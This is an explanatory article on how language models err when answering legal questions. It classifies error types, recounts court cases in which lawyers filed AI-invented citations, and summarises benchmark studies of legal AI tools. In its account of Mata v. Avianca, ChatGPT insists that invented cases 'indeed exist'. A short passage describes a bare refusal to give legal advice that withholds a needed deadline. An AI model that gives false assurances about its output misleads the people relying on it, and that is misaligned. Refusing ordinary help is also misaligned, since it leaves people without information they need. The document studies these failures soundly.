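# Characteristic errors in language model answers to legal and regulatory questions

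## What makes a legal answer wrong

Large language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawyers use them to research cases and draft court filings, and people without a lawyer ask them about evictions, dismissals and deadlines. Many of the answers are correct. The wrong ones tend to repeat a few mistakes. They apply a real rule to a case it doesn't cover, fill gaps in the facts or the law without flagging them, or treat a weak source as settled law. Telling these mistakes apart takes some knowledge of how law is structured and a little of how the models work.

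### Rules and their sources

A legal rule attaches a consequence to a set of conditions. Smith and Gayden (2025), in *Creating Effective Rule Statements*, a handout for law students, sort rules into a few common types. Some list elements that a party must prove, some have the judge weigh competing considerations or add up many factors, and some state a general rule with exceptions. Courts adjust rules as they apply them, so a lawyer often has to assemble the current version from several decisions. In the handout's made-up example, one case treats a witness's description as reliable if the witness saw the whole face clearly, and a second adds that the look must last more than a few seconds. Someone who reads only the first case would miss the time condition.

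The deadline for appealing a civil judgment in the United States federal courts has exceptions. A losing party who wants a higher court to review the judgment must ordinarily file a short document, the notice of appeal, within 30 days after the judgment is entered, which is roughly the day the clerk records it in the docket. Paragraph (a)(1)(A) of the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026), one appeals court's copy of the national rule, sets this period. Paragraph (a)(1)(B) gives every party 60 days if one of them is the United States, a federal agency, or a federal officer or employee sued over official acts. Under later paragraphs, a timely request for a new trial, for instance, restarts the period for every party, and a judge may extend the time for a party who asks soon enough and shows "excusable neglect or good cause".

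In law, an authority is a source that can support a legal claim. Georgetown Law's *Which Court Is Binding?* (2017) defines binding authority as authority a court must follow and persuasive authority as authority it may follow. Loewe's *Sources of Law and Court Systems* lists the United States Constitution first among binding sources; statutes and regulations also bind. The appeal deadline has two binding sources, a statute in which Congress set the 30 and 60 days and Rule 4, which repeats them. The Supreme Court makes the appellate rules under a power Congress gave it, and the rules supplement the statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Reiterates Congress’s Exclusive Role in Regulating Lower Federal Court Jurisdiction* (2017). Georgetown Law's *When and How to Use Secondary Sources and Persuasive Authority* (2018) states that treatises, legal encyclopedias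 and law review articles never bind a court.

Court decisions are also binding, but only on lower courts and only within the deciding court's territory. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) describes the federal hierarchy. The 94 district courts, where cases usually start, bind no other court. A regional court of appeals binds the district courts in its region, and the Supreme Court binds all of these courts on federal law. A Fourth Circuit ruling therefore binds a district judge in North Carolina but is only persuasive authority for one in Ohio. State courts form separate systems, and their names can mislead. New York's Court of Appeals is the state's highest court, while Virginia's is an intermediate one. In civil-law countries, such as France and Germany, courts rely more on codes, and earlier decisions usually have less formal force.

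Only part of a higher court's decision binds the courts below it. They must follow the holding, which is the ruling the higher court had to make to decide the case, but may choose whether to follow its passing remarks, called dicta (*What is necessary and what is wise*, Daily Journal, 2025).

The Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Eisenstein v. City of New York* (2009) is a good example because its holding is so narrow. Irwin Eisenstein and four city employees sued New York City under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the federal government. The government declined to join. Eisenstein lost and filed a notice of appeal 54 days later, arguing that he had 60 days because the United States is a party to every such suit. The Court held that the government is not a "party" for purposes of the deadline when it stays out of a False Claims Act case that a private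 person started, so Eisenstein had 30 days and was too late. The holding does not cover suits in which a federal agency is the defendant.

Before that decision, the answer depended on the region, because the regional appeals courts disagreed on the question. A notice on day 54 was on time in California but late in Colorado. Lawyers call a territory or legal system of this kind a jurisdiction, but they also use the word for a court's power to hear a case.

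Whether an answer is wrong can also depend on the date. The *Appeal Time Clarification Act of 2011* wrote into the statute that the 60-day limit also covers suits against individual federal employees over acts connected with their duties. *Time To Appeal Or Petition For Review Or Certiorari*, a chapter of the Justice Department's manual for its own lawyers, now gives 60 days for those suits. An archived version of the chapter, under the same title, instructed lawyers to follow the 30-day limit. A reader who finds the archived page gets a real government document with an obsolete answer. Rule 4 itself has not changed recently. In its order of April 2026, the Supreme Court (2026) made only one change to the appellate rules for December 1, 2026, to a form for people who cannot afford the filing fees.

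### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model predicts well which piece comes next. Further training steers it toward answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. To answer a question, the model computes how likely each possible next piece is, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. Many current models generate a long stretch of working in the same way before the answer. This procedure does not look up statutes. What the training text said about appeal deadlines affects the answer only through the settings, which make some continuations more likely than others. Because so much writing about civil appeals mentions 30 days, "30 days" can be a likely continuation even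 where a federal agency is a party.

With retrieval, the system first searches a collection of documents, such as a case-law database or the web, and copies the passages it finds into the model's input next to the question. The model then generates an answer using the text of Rule 4, or something like it. The search may still return the wrong passage or only part of the right one, and the model may still generate a sentence that goes beyond what the passage supports.

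### Three errors on one question

In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) say that a source "warrants" a legal claim if it exists, applies, is current, has the status that the answer gives it, and supports the claim. They introduce the idea with the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days.

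A sound answer is short. The ordinary civil deadline is 30 days, but the department is a federal agency, so Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days from entry of the judgment. The person should check the date of entry and whether anyone has filed a motion that restarts the appeal period. The Eastern District of New York's *Notice to Litigant* (2011), a court clerk's form, states both periods in one sentence. If the clerk entered judgment on May 1, 2026, the 60 days end on June 30, while 30 days would end on June 1 (May 31 is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday). On June 10, someone who relies on the shorter period may abandon an appeal they could still file for 20 more days.

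**Overextension** means applying a real rule to facts that its conditions, exceptions, jurisdiction or period of validity exclude. In this case, the answer "Yes, you have 30 days under Rule 4(a)(1)(A)" is an overextension. The rule exists, is in force and concerns the right topic, and the answer would normally have been correct if the opponent had been a private company.

Judges, too, sometimes apply a correct statement of law to a case it doesn't cover. In *Hamer v. Neighborhood Housing Services of Chicago* (2017), the Supreme Court corrected an appeals court that had relied on *Bowles v. Russell* (2007). *Bowles* had called a timely appeal "mandatory and jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to hear a late one. That was correct in *Bowles* because Congress had set the time limit by statute, but the appeals court wrongly applied it to a limit that appears only in a court-made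 rule.

**Gap-filling** means supplying a missing fact, rule or condition by plausible extrapolation, without saying so. The person asking has not said when the clerk entered the judgment, or whether anyone requested a new trial. An answer that gives a calendar date for the deadline assumes an entry date, perhaps the day of the question, and assumes that nobody requested a new trial. A model can also invent law. For example, an answer might include a rule that anyone without a lawyer gets 30 extra days. This resembles the extension in Rule 4(a)(5), but omits the requirement to file a motion and show excusable neglect or good cause.

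The error is leaving an assumption unstated, since nobody can answer a legal question without assuming something. "If the clerk entered judgment on May 1 and nobody has filed a post-judgment motion, the last day is June 30" is a good answer because it states its assumptions, so the reader can see what to check.

**Unearned authority** means giving a claim more legal force or certainty than its source has, by citation, label or tone. It can occur even when the claim is correct. Suppose an answer correctly gives 60 days but cites *Eisenstein* as a Supreme Court holding on the point. The opinion mentions the 60-day period, but that period did not apply in the case, so the remark is not a holding about suits against agencies. Calling the Justice Department's manual "federal law" is a similar error, because it treats a department's instructions to its staff as binding on a court. The syllabus,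 the summary printed above a Supreme Court opinion, also lacks the opinion's authority, and carries a notice that it "constitutes no part of the opinion of the Court".

A chatbot's assurance cannot make a wrong deadline valid, since even a judge's signed order could not do so in *Bowles* (available on FindLaw). The district judge had reopened the time to appeal for longer than the 14 days that the statute allows. The appeal was filed within the judge's period but after the statute's had ended, and the Supreme Court held that the appeals court had no power to hear it.

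One answer can contain all three errors, as this one does: "Yes. Under Rule 4(a)(1)(A) you have until June 1, and the Supreme Court has settled that a veteran who misses that date can never appeal." The first error is overextension, because the 30-day rule does not apply to a case against a federal agency. The second is gap-filling, because the June 1 date assumes a judgment entered on May 1 and no later motions, and the person mentioned neither. The last clause has unearned authority, because the Supreme Court has not settled that question about veterans, and the rule allows a judge to extend the time even after it has run out. Correcting one error does not correct the others. If June 1 were changed to June 30, the date would still depend on a judgment day that the answer made up.

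### Why a real citation is not enough

Two further errors concern the citation itself. **Fabrication** means citing a case, provision or quotation that does not exist, such as an imaginary appeals court decision in which a veteran lost for filing on day 70. A search of a reliable database will usually expose it. **Misgrounding** means citing a real source for a proposition it does not support. For example, "You have 60 days under Rule 4(a)(5)" gives the correct period and cites a real rule, but that paragraph deals with extensions. Someone has to read the source to catch this error.

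The categories overlap. The answer that cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) for a 30-day deadline against the department is overextended, and its citation is also misgrounded, because the paragraph, read with the exceptions it names, does not support that deadline for this person. Without the citation, the answer would still be overextended. Many researchers call all of these errors **hallucinations**, roughly meaning generated statements that are false or that their stated sources do not support. Their exact definitions differ, so a hallucination rate means little unless the definition used is also given.

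A user's question may contain a **false premise**, a mistaken assumption that a good answer has to correct before offering any help. "How do I meet my 30-day deadline against the department?" contains one if the period is actually 60 days. An answer can also go wrong by withholding information the person needs. "I cannot give legal advice; please consult a lawyer" includes no false statement about the deadline, but it leaves out the 60-day period. The **response policy** is the choice among answering, narrowing the answer, asking for facts, warning, correcting a premise and abstaining. A system can choose badly even when every sentence it generates is true.

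A legal answer can cite a real, relevant rule and still be wrong. Someone who looks up Rule 4(a)(1)(A) will find that it exists, is current and governs the time to appeal in civil cases. Even the sentence "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day period" is accurate. But as Taranukhin and Shwartz point out, the answer fails because the rule does not apply to these facts or support this conclusion. Checking this requires more than the 30-day sentence, because the reader also has to know who the opponent is and what the next paragraph of the rule says.

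Retrieval can make the wrong source look even better. A search for "veteran", "appeal" and "30 days" might well turn up a sentence in the Justice Department's current manual, which applies the 30-day limit "where the government is representing a non-government individual, such as a veteran". The sentence is authentic and matches the question almost word for word, but it concerns veterans whom government lawyers represent, and this person was suing the government.

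## Errors that courts have found in filings

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Their client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers argued that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, they used ChatGPT after having trouble finding federal decisions through their limited research subscription. Their filing cited at least six cases that do not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and *Martinez v. Delta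 Airlines*. The invented opinions included their own quotations and citations.

Avianca's lawyers exposed the errors when they looked up the cases and told the court they were "unable to locate" several of them. Judge P. Kevin Castel could not find them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. The lawyers submitted copies generated by ChatGPT, whose output had also stated that the cases "indeed exist". Castel called one of the legal analyses in them "gibberish". He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the opinions after the court had questioned them. Besides paying the fine, they had to write to Mata and to every real judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. On the same day, Castel dismissed the suit, holding that the two-year limit had expired and that the bankruptcy had not paused it.

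### A database of court decisions

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on such errors. To qualify, a decision must discuss the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and the court must find, or at least imply, that a party relied on hallucinated content. An accusation from the other side is not enough. Charlotin uses "hallucinated content" mostly to mean fake citations, but he also includes other kinds of AI-generated argument.

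Charlotin sorts the erroneous material into fabricated, falsely quoted, misrepresented and outdated. False quotations are also fabrication, and misrepresented case law is misgrounding. Outdated material includes decisions that a later court has overturned, so relying on such material is a form of overextension. One filing can fall into several categories. The entry for *Mata* lists ten items of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

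The list has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated the total at 712 decisions on December 29, 2025, about 90% of them written that year. Charlotin listed 1,455 on May 17, 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, gives Charlotin's total on October 10 as 2,184, and Robert reports that it had reached 2,334 by November 23.

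Within 2026, however, the numbers have been falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but some of the fall may only reflect the time that decisions take to reach the database. The four figures add up to 1,390. If they go by date of decision, that leaves 944 from 2025 and earlier, but the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025. In that case, more than 200 older decisions were added late, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise in the same way. An October snapshot fits this reading. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how models handle missing legal authority, reports 2,203 matters on a public tracker, apparently the same one, with 1,264 of them from 2026, which again leaves about 940 for earlier years. In both sets of figures, 2026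 already accounts for more decisions than all previous years together.

A test of ChatGPT gives some reason to doubt that newer models are always better in this respect. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions, each of which was once the default for free users, and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the case name did not match the volume and page number. About 25% of citations from early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The test included no later models, so Charlotin could still be right about the models that people used in 2026. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and that these cases are less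 famous and take longer to check.

### Which errors the courts record

Charlotin's entries allow a rough estimate of how common each category is. A hand count of the 50 decisions that Charlotin lists for January 9–23, 2026 gives these figures:

| Category | Entries out of 50 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated material | 47 | 94% |
| Misrepresented material | 17 | 34% |
| False quotations | 10 | 20% |
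| Outdated material | 2 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many entries fall into several categories. Fabrication is the only recorded error in 26 of the 50 entries. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), published in the same month, also ranks fabricated citations first, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations.

Two weeks of decisions cannot show whether the mix of errors is changing, though some judges think it is. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 over a reply brief with quotations, citations and assertions that the cases did not support. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the same court's observation that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or statements of law. This is plausible, because a lawyer who has heard of *Mata* may check only that a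 case exists, but it is one court's impression. Testing it would require counting errors by month across the whole database, and even a rising share of misquoted cases could mean only that judges had started to look for them.

### A real case can still be the wrong one

*United States v. Farris* is an example of errors that involve only real cases. John Farris pleaded guilty to federal charges in Kentucky. At sentencing, the judge applied a two-level increase because Farris had played a leading role in drug trafficking. The increase came under section 3B1.1(c) of the Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges use to calculate a recommended range. Farris appealed it with a court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), issued on April 3, addresses Howe's two briefs and leaves the appeal undecided.

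The briefs attributed one invented quotation to the official commentary on the Guidelines and two to earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. The judges found none of the quoted words in those sources and nothing substantially similar in any other relevant authority. That made it unlikely that someone had copied a real quotation and attributed it to the wrong source.

The briefs also got both decisions wrong, a clear case of misgrounding. According to Howe, the court in *Washington* had reversed an increase on similar facts, when it had actually upheld one.

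The error in citing *Anthony* is subtler. The court in that case did throw out an increase, so a quick look at the outcome would have seemed to confirm the brief. But it did so on a narrow point about the counting method for a different increase, under section 3B1.1(a), which had no bearing on Farris. Citing the case for Farris was overextension. The brief also added a quotation saying there was "no evidence" that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone else, although the defendant in *Anthony* had conceded being a director and supervisor. Presenting generated words as the court's own made the claim seem more authoritative than it was.

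The judges first became suspicious because of the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI product for lawyers that Thomson Reuters sells as part of its Westlaw research service. The court ordered Howe to submit a copy of every authority cited and to explain who had written the briefs. Howe answered that a staff member had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and that he had then worked on it for six hours. He admitted that he had not properly checked it. He had never faced discipline in a 40-year career.

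The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse Farris's lawyer. It refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent the opinion to its chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

Courts have found errors in filings by other lawyers who used AI products made for the profession. In *Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal*, a California case from May 2025, Charlotin records that a lawyer who used Lexis+ AI cited one fabricated case and misrepresented two others. The lawyer pointed out to the court that the vendor had advertised "hallucination-free legal citations".

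A corrected filing can still contain a false statement of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses *Leiske v. Kidd*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided on November 13, 2026. After learning that the quotations in a brief did not exist, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. Brinsa adds that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined the lawyer $2,500. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had been cited to support. The court called this a coverup. A made-up rule is harder to spot without a citation because the reader has nothing to look up.

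### Who files the material

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn, uses Charlotin's database to examine which American lawyers submit such filings. It covers 114 cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 in which the opponent or the court traced errors to a lawyer's suspected or proven use of AI. Of the 129 firms involved, half were solo practices, another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35. The rest were in matters such as bankruptcy that do not divide neatly into two sides. Five lawyers appeared more than once, one of them in four cases within 30 days.

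The analysis does not show that small firms make these errors at a higher rate, because it does not compare how many filings each group makes or how often each uses AI. Pfefferkorn also points out that solo and small practices dominate the American profession. Still, a higher rate would not be surprising. Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads and limited support, and a lawyer working alone has no colleague to check the citations.

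The figures on tools have a similar weakness. Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the tool used, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. By October 2026, Vaquill had counted 587 US entries that involved a lawyer. About 57 named ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. In 466, the tool field read "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT may lead only because more lawyers use it or admit to using it.

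In most of the American cases, the people who made the errors were representing themselves. Pfefferkorn excluded 160 such cases, more than the total number of lawyer cases in the sample, and a year later Vaquill counted 885 among 1,492 entries. Liu and colleagues note that these litigants have no access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that a chatbot can generate a fake case.

Pfefferkorn found no prosecutors among the US entries in Charlotin's database up to October 2025. In January 2026 Charlotin added *Kjoller v. California*, in which a prosecutor's filing contained a fabricated case and misrepresented both a case and a legal rule. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor who had used generative AI, had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings.

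Much less is known about errors by judges and arbitrators. Charlotin includes some judicial decisions, but only as an exception to its usual rule, when someone has alleged the use of AI and nobody has confirmed it. Vaquill found about 20 US entries that named neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant, a group that includes judges, experts, prosecutors and others. Arbitrators, whom parties can choose to decide a dispute instead of a court, often issue confidential rulings, so an invented authority in one might never become public. These errors can do more damage than errors in a brief. A judge can disregard a false case that a lawyer cites, but an order that relies on one takes effect unless someone gets it corrected or overturned.

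### What the count leaves out

The database's count of decisions can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many of those contain errors that went unchallenged. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students in temporary jobs at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use grows that fast, the number of bad filings can rise while the risk in each one falls. The 6.57% that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1 is a rate, but it is a share of the citations that the model generated, before any lawyer had the chance to remove bad ones.

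In many entries, the court issued only a warning rather than a sanction. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 that recorded a professional sanction. Coverage also varies by country, and Charlotin says it is best for the United States because court information is more accessible there. Other trackers use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October 2026 by including suspected ones, so the two totals are not comparable.

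The larger problem is that some errors are much easier to notice than others. An opposing lawyer can search for an invented case and find nothing, as happened in *Mata*. This check is now slightly harder because real decisions quote the fake citations they condemn, and a search may find those decisions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a notice that the research service Lexis is adding to such decisions to warn readers of "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". A search does not reveal that a real case has been misread, and judges and opposing lawyers have limited time to read every decision cited.

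Of the 50 January entries, 17 record misrepresented material, and all 17 also record fabricated material or a false quotation. Courts may start reading the other citations closely only after one has turned out to be fake. Or a judge may have no reason to suspect AI without a fake, in which case the decision never enters the database. Lawyers misdescribed cases long before they had chatbots, and when Liu and colleagues ran an automated citation checker on briefs from before the arrival of language models, it found several errors there too. Under either explanation, the 34% in the table is probably too low as an estimate of how often AI-assisted filings misstate real cases, but the size of the gap can't be determined from the database.

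## Case-law questions answered from memory and with search

Court records show only the errors that somebody caught, so researchers measure how often models get case law wrong by asking them large sets of questions and checking every answer. Two studies led by researchers at Stanford University did this with models and products from 2023 and 2024. The first tested models answering from memory, and the second tested commercial research tools that search a legal database before answering. The error rates are out of date, but the same kinds of error still appear in court filings.

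### What the models knew about cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, drew 5,000 published decisions from each level of the federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 about these cases, without search.

The 14 tasks had three levels of difficulty. The easiest covered information from a decision's heading: whether the case exists, which court decided it, its citation, and who wrote the opinion. The middle level required some knowledge of the opinion, such as whether the court affirmed or reversed, a quotation, a case it cites, or the year in which a later decision overruled it. The hardest tasks were to determine whether two cases agree, or to describe a case's facts, its path through the courts before and after the decision, its central legal question,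 or its holding.

Dahl and colleagues define a hallucination as an answer that conflicts with the facts about the case, and they do not count refusals. For nine tasks, they checked the answers against existing databases. They had no answer key for the other five, so they asked each question twice, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false. This method misses a wrong answer that the model gives twice, so the rates for these tasks are minimums.

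On the tasks with an answer key, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 in between. The court made a large difference, as GPT-4's rates on six of the tasks show:

| Task | Level | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the court | Low | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Name the opinion's author | Low | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Affirmed or reversed? | Moderate | 40% | 49% | Not asked |
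| Name a case the opinion cites | Moderate | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| State the central legal question | High | At least 57% | At least 81% | At least 76% |
| State the holding | High | At least 60% | At least 83% | At least 77% |

Some of the lower figures make the model look more knowledgeable than it is. The prompt included each case's citation, and a citation to the *U.S. Reports*, the official series of Supreme Court opinions, identifies the court. Guessing "affirmed or reversed" at random would be wrong half the time, so 49% is no better than chance. The other models did worse on Supreme Court holdings, with minimum rates of 73% for GPT-3.5, 78% for PaLM 2 and 92% for Llama 2.

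The models did better on famous cases. Among Supreme Court decisions, the error rates of every model except Llama 2 dropped steeply for the most prominent tenth, by a measure based on citations in other decisions. Errors were least common for cases from 1953 to 1969 and more common for very old and very recent ones. A system that generates likely text should behave roughly like this, since people have written far more about famous cases. But fame doesn't fully explain the errors, because the models did worst on cases from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which is among the most influential in the country. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, the models also named a few justices far too often, supplying a plausible name when they didn't know the right one. Llama 2 favored Joseph Story, a famous justice of the early 19th century.

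Adding three worked examples to the prompt made little difference overall, but it greatly changed the results for quotations. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a quotation from an appeals court decision, it hallucinated 0.1% of the time without examples and 64% with them. Because refusals do not count as hallucinations, the most likely explanation is that GPT-4 mostly declined until the examples showed that the user expected a quotation. If so, the examples made GPT-4 more willing to answer without changing what it knew about the cases.

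### False premises and misplaced confidence

Dahl and colleagues mention that ChatGPT once produced a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that legalized same-sex marriage throughout the United States. Ginsburg had joined the majority, so the question "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" contains a false premise.

To test this systematically, the researchers wrote two sets of questions about real cases. One asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented. The other asked in which year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it had never overruled. Any answer that supplied the requested information counted as a hallucination. For Supreme Court cases, the rates were as follows:

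| Model | Invented dissent | Invented overruling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 82% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 3% |

Llama 2 appears to do extremely well on questions with false premises, but it often rejected them by wrongly stating that the case or the judge did not exist. The same habit greatly hurt its performance on questions with true premises, so a test of false premises also needs ordinary questions.

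The study also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers gets about 80 of them right. The researchers estimated confidence by sampling ten answers to the same question and counting how many agreed with the model's most likely answer. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. It was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors on the ordinary tasks but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

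Asking the model again is therefore a weak check, because it may well repeat the error. This also suggests that the minimum error rates for the hardest tasks are well below the true rates, since the researchers could detect only errors that the model did not repeat.

### Research tools with a legal database

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, both started selling AI tools that retrieve material from their own databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*.

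The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024, before running the test, so that they could not pick questions based on which ones the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as the author of an opinion. The remaining 22 had false premises. For example, one asked for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels.

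The researchers classified each answer by whether it was correct and whether it was grounded. A correct answer is factually right and relevant, and a single false statement makes an answer incorrect. A grounded answer supports its key statements with citations to relevant legal documents. For example, if a tool answers that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Obergefell*, the answer is correct and grounded. If the tool cites nothing, the answer is correct but ungrounded. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, the answer is misgrounded.

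The results use three labels based on these properties. An accurate answer is correct and grounded. A hallucinated answer is incorrect or misgrounded, which covers much more than citing a nonexistent case. An incomplete answer is a refusal or a correct answer without citations.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
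| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | 62% | About 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI appears as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often gave no usable answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rates are about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and 45% for Ask Practical Law AI.

Westlaw's tool also gave longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for a false statement. Length can explain only part of the gap. If both tools had made errors at the same rate per word, Westlaw's rate would have been roughly 26%, compared with 17% for Lexis+ AI, but it was 33%.

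All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without search. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit of retrieval, because the researchers' prompt told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, while the commercial tools received only the question. Human judgment also adds some uncertainty. A fourth marker, who labeled 48 of the answers without seeing the original labels, agreed with them 85% of the time.

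### Four kinds of legal mistake

Magesh and colleagues describe four kinds of mistake in the hallucinated answers: misunderstanding a holding, confusing the people in a case, ignoring the order of authority, and fabrication.

Answers that misstated a holding often gave its opposite. *Robers v. United States* (2014) concerned how much a borrower must repay after obtaining loans by fraud. An answer from Westlaw's tool cited the case for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan money. The Supreme Court had held that only the return of the money itself counts. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a state supreme court decision without mentioning that the decision had struck the law down. The brief in *United States v. Farris* also stated the opposite of a case's actual outcome.

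Much of a judicial opinion describes what the parties did and argued, and the tools sometimes attributed this material to the court. Westlaw's tool, for example, incorrectly described the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* as recognizing users' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game *Second Life*. The passage in the opinion is about an announcement by the defendant, Linden, which ran the game.

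The tools also made errors about the relative authority of courts and decisions. One Westlaw answer included the false claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the United States Supreme Court on a question of federal law. No state court has that power, and the Nebraska decision does not mention the earlier case. A Lexis+ AI answer relied on a California rule that had let police search a car for identification documents, and cited the decision that overturned the rule as support for it.

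In many other answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote the answer first, then added citations, leaving out any case that Westlaw's warning system had marked as bad law. Such a filter would leave the overruled rule in the answer and remove the citation, the reader's only clue to the problem.

Tools with retrieval could also fabricate law. In bankruptcy, a creditor can file a complaint asking the court to rule that the debtor must still pay a particular debt. Westlaw's tool stated that a paragraph of Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes the deadline for such complaints jurisdictional, which would mean a court has no power to hear a late one. The rule has no such paragraph. The deadline is probably not jurisdictional either, because the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004)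 that the deadlines under a related bankruptcy rule are not. An appeals court similarly confused limits set by court rules with limits set by statute in *Hamer*.

The researchers traced this answer to a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the search had returned. The decision was real, but *Kontrick* had probably made it obsolete. The tool presented the decision's view as the text of a national rule, which made an outdated lower-court opinion look like binding law. The answer thus combines a fabricated provision with overextension in time and unearned authority.

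### Where the mistakes came from

The tools displayed the documents they had found, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and identify four likely causes.

Naive retrieval means that the search failed to find the most relevant sources. The "moral wrong doctrine" concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, but Lexis+ AI answered a question about it by relying on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept with a similar name. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI found documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on negligence law, which a lawyer would have identified as the issue before searching.

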